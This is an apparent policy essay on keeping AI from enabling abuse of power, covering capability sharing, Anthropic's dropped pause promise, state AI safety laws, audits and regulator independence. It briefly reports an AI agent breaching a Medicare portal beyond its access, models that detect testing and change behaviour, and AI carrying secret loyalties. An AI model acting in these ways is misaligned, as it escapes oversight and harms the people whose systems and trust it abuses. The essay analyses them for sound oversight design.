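To prevent exclusive access, Forethought wants developers to share capabilities as widely as is safe. But the more people who can use a dangerous capability, the more likely one of them is to misuse it or let somebody steal it.

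If each organisation with access has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with 100. The first few organisations may provide most of the protection against monopoly, if they have different interests and would object to one another's abuses. Ten agencies under the same minister would add leak risk without adding much protection.

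Forethought suggests that who gets access to AI should depend on the capability. AI that helps with political strategy should usually be available to everyone, or at least to all political parties, since it does less harm when rivals have it too. Companies should give advanced hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and several groups should monitor how the tools are used. Staff and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, because they need it to detect sophisticated secret loyalties. Only a few people should use AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies should monitor them.

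Withholding a capability from everyone doesn't fully solve the problem, because if one insider can get around the restriction, that person has the monopoly that sharing the capability would have prevented.

Companies already face a mild form of this conflict over information. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share its complete risk reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees. It said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The change makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

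### Who could remove the limits

Each of these limits has somebody who could weaken or remove it.

| Limit | Who could remove it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | The legislature, or a president whose legal interpretations bind the agents | Disputes that go to randomly chosen judges |
| Developers' rules | The company's leaders | Contracts that promise the rules to customers |
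| Loyalty audits | The company, if it chooses the auditors and their access | Auditors with a legal right to inspect |
| Divided command | A head of state who appoints the approvers or can rewrite the rules | Appointments by separate authorities |
| Several suppliers | Procurement officials, or suppliers that merge | Public reasons for excluding a supplier |
| Shared capabilities | Whoever controls the model | Users who have their own copies |

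A company can drop a limit that it sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It dropped this promise to pause on 24 February 2026, after 29 months.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer showed that the risk was low, but they didn't prove that it was high. This gave the company only a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act. Federal policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more capable models alone. Anthropic also argued in its revised policy that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief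 science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's promise to pause had never been absolute. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They say that Anthropic still gave the impression that the commitment was binding, and that some people have lost trust in the company as a result. They nevertheless prefer an openly weaker policy to one the company wouldn't follow, partly because the promise to pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous.

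Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched. It also kept its existing protections against people seeking chemical or biological weapons, which it had found practical. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy made these protections stronger than they would otherwise have been. A commitment can therefore have lasting effects even if the company later abandons it.

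The case suggests that a voluntary limit is fragile when it is expensive and rivals don't share it. Anthropic also needed no outsider's permission to change its policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the case concerns one company under competitive pressure, and nothing suggests that its leaders wanted to seize power. A rule against helping with coups would probably lose a company few sales, so competition should threaten it less, and the main danger would be a leader who wanted to break it.

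Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed limits, but argues that the limits would still reduce the risk, because many people might seize power only if it were easy. An executive who could insert a secret loyalty into an AI system in an afternoon might be tempted to do it, but might never start if he first had to dismiss the auditors and dismantle the security. The frequency of coup attempts varies far more between regions than their success rate does, which is consistent with obstacles working largely by discouraging people from trying.

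Removing a limit can also warn others, who may still be strong enough to object, but the warning is weaker when the change has ordinary reasons behind it. Williams and Freund largely agreed with Anthropic's reasons, and a plotter could point to reckless competitors and the harm from delay. Forethought therefore recommends designing the limits early and making them easy to keep, so that a leader who wants to remove them has fewer believable excuses.

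## Proposed reforms of oversight bodies and public authority

If someone removes a limit from an AI system, the change can alert others, but this achieves little unless a court, regulator or legislature understands the warning and can respond. Reformers have proposed ways to protect these bodies from each of the three weaknesses, and lawmakers have done the most about low oversight. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to disclose more about catastrophic risks. These laws would do little about an official who misuses a system inside her own agency, as in the tax case.

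### Technical staff and access to logs

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this even though it couldn't check the program's method, which the manufacturer kept as a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting the score decide a sentence. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that anyone with statistical training could have assessed the method if the company had disclosed it. A court in that position needs both the right to see the method and its own expert to evaluate it.

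Legislatures need technical staff too. The US Congress had its own in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. Borrowing experts from AI companies costs less, but those experts may hope to go back to the companies.

For government systems, the most useful information is often a record of who changed what. An inspector in the tax case would need to see that, and when, somebody added membership of certain associations as an input. If the agency keeps the only copy of the log, it can delete the entry or label it "fraud update". A law could require the system to send a record of every change directly to the inspector's own server, and could let him run test cases through the system.

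Rost argues that disclosure works less well as AI becomes more capable, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. He bases this on a comparison of six oversight arrangements, which he rated by himself and offers as a source of hypotheses. The most capable models in his sample also had the weakest rules, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak rules made disclosure less effective. A program that ranks taxpayers is much closer to the risk-scoring tool COMPAS than to those models, so disclosure should still work for it.

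### What the new laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the strictest audit rules of the three state laws. From 2028, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act relies more on a new state office, which will receive companies' quarterly assessments of the risks from their internal use of AI, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

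The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The state's AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks.

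| Measure | Outside check | Who can enforce it | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit by a firm the company hires | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | State office receives reports, no compulsory audit | Attorney general and financial services department | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
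| California SB 813 | Private certifiers approved by the state | Certifiers, by withdrawing a certificate | Loss of protection in lawsuits | Not enacted in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors | State agency | Mainly removal from the register | Not enacted in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Commission can test models or appoint experts to do so | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
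| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator the company hires | Nobody | None | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |

Illinois could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for a first violation, while the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, whereas the Illinois act relies on fines.

### How independent the audits are

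SB 315 forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. But the company still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The company also redacts the report before publishing it and sending it to the state. If the state obtains an unredacted copy, the law exempts that copy from public-records requests.

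The audit covers whether the company has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. A company could therefore write a weak framework and pass by following it. It could also weaken a strong framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It would have required an explanation, which Anthropic gave anyway.

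An evaluator who works inside the company all year could catch things that an annual audit misses. Suppose a chief executive switches off a safeguard for ten working days. An auditor who examines ten randomly chosen days out of 250 has a 34% chance of picking at least one of those days. An evaluator with a 20% chance of noticing on any given day would have an 89% chance of noticing during the ten days. But people who share an office for years tend to trust each other. If that trust cut the daily chance to 3%, the evaluator's overall chance would fall to 26%, below the auditor's. Companies could reduce this problem by rotating evaluators, and an outside body could employ them and receive their findings directly.

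The White House accord leaves the details of oversight to the companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

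The board committee is the accord's most useful idea for preventing abuse by a company's own leader, because it gives the auditor someone other than the chief executive to report to. It will help only if the chief executive can't replace the committee's members. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord allows for its measures to become law eventually. Until then, a company that abandons them risks little more than embarrassment.

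### What counts as an incident

Companies in Illinois and New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

These deadlines could have led to an earlier warning in Australia, where OpenAI waited at least 29 days to report its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. A 72-hour rule would have brought the warning forward by about 26 days, and California's rule by about 14. Neither would have shortened the roughly 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, because the reporting period starts only when the company has reason to believe an incident has occurred.

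But the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted as an incident in Illinois. The act covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. It also covers some incidents that cause even one death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The breach seems to have harmed nobody physically, so it would qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk the same way, and Illinois's definition closely follows theirs.

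Abuse of power fits these definitions even less well. The tax case, for example, would not cause 50 deaths. The Illinois act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and an official who misuses AI will usually claim to be acting lawfully. Legislators could add a separate duty for public agencies to report when an AI system has selected people on political grounds, or when somebody has changed a system without the required approval. Agencies might report too little, since the official who decides whether to report may be the one responsible. The Illinois and New York laws partly avoid this problem by letting members of the public report incidents directly to the state, although people can report only the incidents they can see.

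### Somebody who has to decide

A country can make authority less fragmented by naming a lead body for AI abuses. Any office that learned of an abuse would have to notify the lead body, which would have a deadline to act or publish its reasons for not acting. The other offices could keep their powers. In the tax case, the data protection authority could no longer close its file on the grounds that the matter belonged to the ombudsman.

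Notification rules often fail to ensure that incident reports reach everyone who needs them. SB 315 says that Illinois officials "may" pass reports on to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government, so a report could go no further than the office that receives it. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the organisation whose computers an AI agent has entered. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already have. But each new recipient could leak details that help an attacker, and too many notifications can bury the important ones, as nearly happened with Services Australia's public inbox.

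The lead body may need emergency powers, because a full investigation of the tax agency could take a year. It could be allowed to suspend a system for 14 days, after which the system would restart unless a court extended the suspension. The time limit would protect lawful programmes from a careless or captured lead body. The body could evade this limit by issuing a new suspension every two weeks, so the law would also have to forbid repeated suspensions for the same reason.

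Expiry dates matter even more for a head of government's emergency powers. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year, and presidents have kept one about Iran in force since 1979. Congress can end an emergency by resolution, but the president can veto it. In a chamber of 100 members, overriding the veto would take 67 votes. If the emergency expired unless the chamber voted to continue it, 51 opponents would be enough to end it. An expiry date doesn't help when a leader controls the majority, as Mexico's ruling party did when it changed how the country chooses judges.

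### One regulator or several

A single national regulator can bring scarce experts together and give companies one set of rules. Rost gives his highest rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order a recall. By contrast, no American body monitors how sentencing programs perform across the states. But Rost also recognises that because the states choose their programs independently, one bad decision can't affect the whole country.

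*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues for several centres of authority. It claims that some AI systems have become centres of power and proposes applying the principles of separated powers and federalism to them. But it also criticises existing rules for treating AI as a product in one law and as infrastructure in another, which creates overlapping and contradictory duties. Several regulators would therefore need to agree on what each is responsible for.

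Whether one national regulator or several state regulators would work better depends on the risk of capture and the supply of experts. Suppose a national regulator normally acts on 80% of serious violations, but on only 10% when a government friendly to the companies controls it. If that happens a quarter of the time, it will act on about 63% overall. Three state regulators that each act independently on 50% of violations would together act on about 88%. But if they had to compete for the same few experts and each acted on only 20%, they would together act on about 49%, and the national regulator would be better.

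In the United States, the federal government and the states also disagree over who has the power to regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation away from the states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but only Congress or a court can override those laws (known as *pre-emption*). New York was still preparing to enforce its law in November 2026, when its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

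Supporters of pre-emption object to what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call an emerging patchwork of state laws. On catastrophic risk, however, California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Hochul insisted on changes that brought New York's law closer to California's because she thought the original bill was too vague. A company can largely satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point, such as reporting within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect created a national framework without federal action. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026),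 so companies can't easily avoid their laws.

The better argument for federal law is that states have little power over federal agencies and can't see the secrets that national security requires. That is a reason to add federal oversight, but it doesn't require abolishing state oversight, especially before a federal replacement exists. A federal law could set minimum duties and let states add to them. SB 315 already offers another compromise, which lets a company comply by following federal rules that Illinois accepts as equivalent, including on audits. Illinois's legislators do see the appeal of central control, though, since the same act forbids the state's cities from regulating advanced AI models.

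### Protecting people who resist

Fixed terms make it slower to replace watchdogs. If a five-member commission has five-year terms and one member leaves each year, a new president can appoint a majority within three years. With ten-year terms and a departure every two years, the president would normally appoint only two members in a four-year term. The president could still leave seats empty until the commission had too few members to make decisions, unless members could stay until their successors took office.

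A law can also restrict the reasons for dismissal or set a procedure for it, though a procedural rule may only delay a dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. Several sued, and in *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law. She didn't reinstate them, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

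Allowing removal only for misconduct or neglect gives stronger protection, but courts may reject it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't protect the single director of the federal consumer finance regulator in this way, because the president must be able to control officials who use executive power. The objection has some force, since voters can't directly remove a bad watchdog whom the president can't dismiss. A watchdog that investigates and publishes but can't punish anyone raises this concern less. It could report to the legislature, as many national audit offices do.

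One way to protect a regulator's budget is to charge the companies it oversees. Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers pay what the state agency estimates the scheme will cost to run, so the agency depends less on annual votes in the legislature. The companies can't refuse to pay after a critical report, but they can still lobby legislators to change the formula. The bill passed by 110 votes to none in one house and 52 to five in the other with AI companies' backing, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. It is unclear how the same legislators would treat a regulator that those companies wanted to weaken, though the companies' support doesn't show that the law is weak. New York's new research centre, which will help review companies' safety frameworks, has $55 million in donations and capital funding, so its independence will depend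 partly on the donors.

Whistleblower laws protect people who already have access to the evidence. Under SB 315, companies can't punish staff who manage safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share those complaints with their officers and directors every quarter. The act allows them to withhold a complaint from an officer or director it accuses, but doesn't require them to. These protections cover only staff with safety responsibilities, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who found a secret loyalty would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Anonymity also fails when few people know the secret, because if only five engineers have seen the code, the chief executive can move all five to other work.

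Giving outsiders a right to sue would help when officials are too frightened or too loyal to act. SB 315 doesn't create such a right, and only the attorney general can seek its main penalties in court. If the attorney general has a 50% chance of suing over an abuse, and each of 20 victims independently has a 5% chance, letting the victims sue would raise the chance of at least one lawsuit from 50% to 82%. But victims would usually have to show a court that the abuse harmed them, which they may be unable to do without the agency's logs. The right would also invite weak claims, and a wealthy company could pay for lawsuits that kept an honest regulator busy for years. Courts could limit this by dismissing weak claims early and making claimants who sue in bad faith pay costs.

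### AI tools for overseers and citizens

AI could reduce the shortage of expert staff. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) warn that an obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders get around human checks. They also write that AI agents could help citizens by guiding them through complicated decisions, shielding them from surveillance and manipulation, and acting as advocates that assert their rights and help them organise.

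An advocate could help a great deal in the tax case, where nobody can see the pattern from a single letter. Suppose members of the targeted associations make up 2% of taxpayers, and 50 people who have received audit letters let an agent compare their cases. If the agency had chosen them without regard to membership, there would be about a 0.3% chance that five or more were members. Finding that many would justify an inspection, but it wouldn't prove abuse, because members who already suspect a plot may be more likely to share their letters, and that alone could produce the result.

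Lazar and Cuéllar don't want agents to take over democratic decisions. They argue that people who lose a vote or a dispute need to see how others reached the decision in order to accept it, and that a very complex AI system makes this hard to see. An inspector could therefore use an agent to search a million log entries, but should personally decide whether to suspend the system and should give reasons that a taxpayer can understand.

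The inspector may also depend on the companies he oversees for his AI agent. A supplier could learn from his questions what he is investigating, or withdraw the tool during a dispute. Its model might also miss more of its maker's violations. Suppose a leading company's model finds 80% of other companies' violations but only 20% of its maker's, while a weaker model that the inspector runs on his own computers finds 60% of everyone's. If the leading company commits half the violations, its model will find 50% overall, fewer than the weaker one. Lazar and Cuéllar's hopes for democratic agents depend on open and decentralised access to advanced models, which would make it possible for the inspector to run his own. Doing so would cost money, and he would still need staff who could check the model's work.

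### Three reforms in the tax case

Suppose the country in the tax case adopts three reforms before the agency head changes the software.

The first reform gives the inspector a live copy of the system's logs and two people who can read them, which restores the inspector's ability to notice changes. When the contractor adds association membership as an input, the inspector's staff see the change the same day. They run old tax returns through both versions and find that opposition donors rank much higher on the new list. They can run the same test if postcodes are used instead.

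The second makes the inspectorate the lead body. It must decide within ten days whether the change looks like an abuse, and it can suspend the new input for 14 days while a court considers the matter. This restores the ability to *decide* and to *act*. The suspension covers only the new input, so ordinary audits continue and the agency head can't easily claim that the inspector is protecting tax cheats.

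The third reform lets only the legislature remove the inspector, and only for misconduct and by a two-thirds vote. It also fixes his budget for five years and lets audited taxpayers sue. These measures help the defence *withstand retaliation*. The agency head's friends in government can still attack the inspector in the press, but they can't dismiss him before the court rules, and the taxpayers can continue the case if he resigns.

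Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country without the reforms has a 20% chance of noticing the abuse, a 30% chance of deciding and acting if it notices, and a 40% chance of withstanding retaliation if it acts. It would then stop the abuse 2.4% of the time. Raising those chances to 80%, 70% and 70% would increase that to 39%. The first reform alone would achieve only 9.6%, the second 5.6% and the third 4.2%. A government that paid for the logs but left the inspector easy to dismiss would therefore stop much less abuse than the improvement in oversight suggests.
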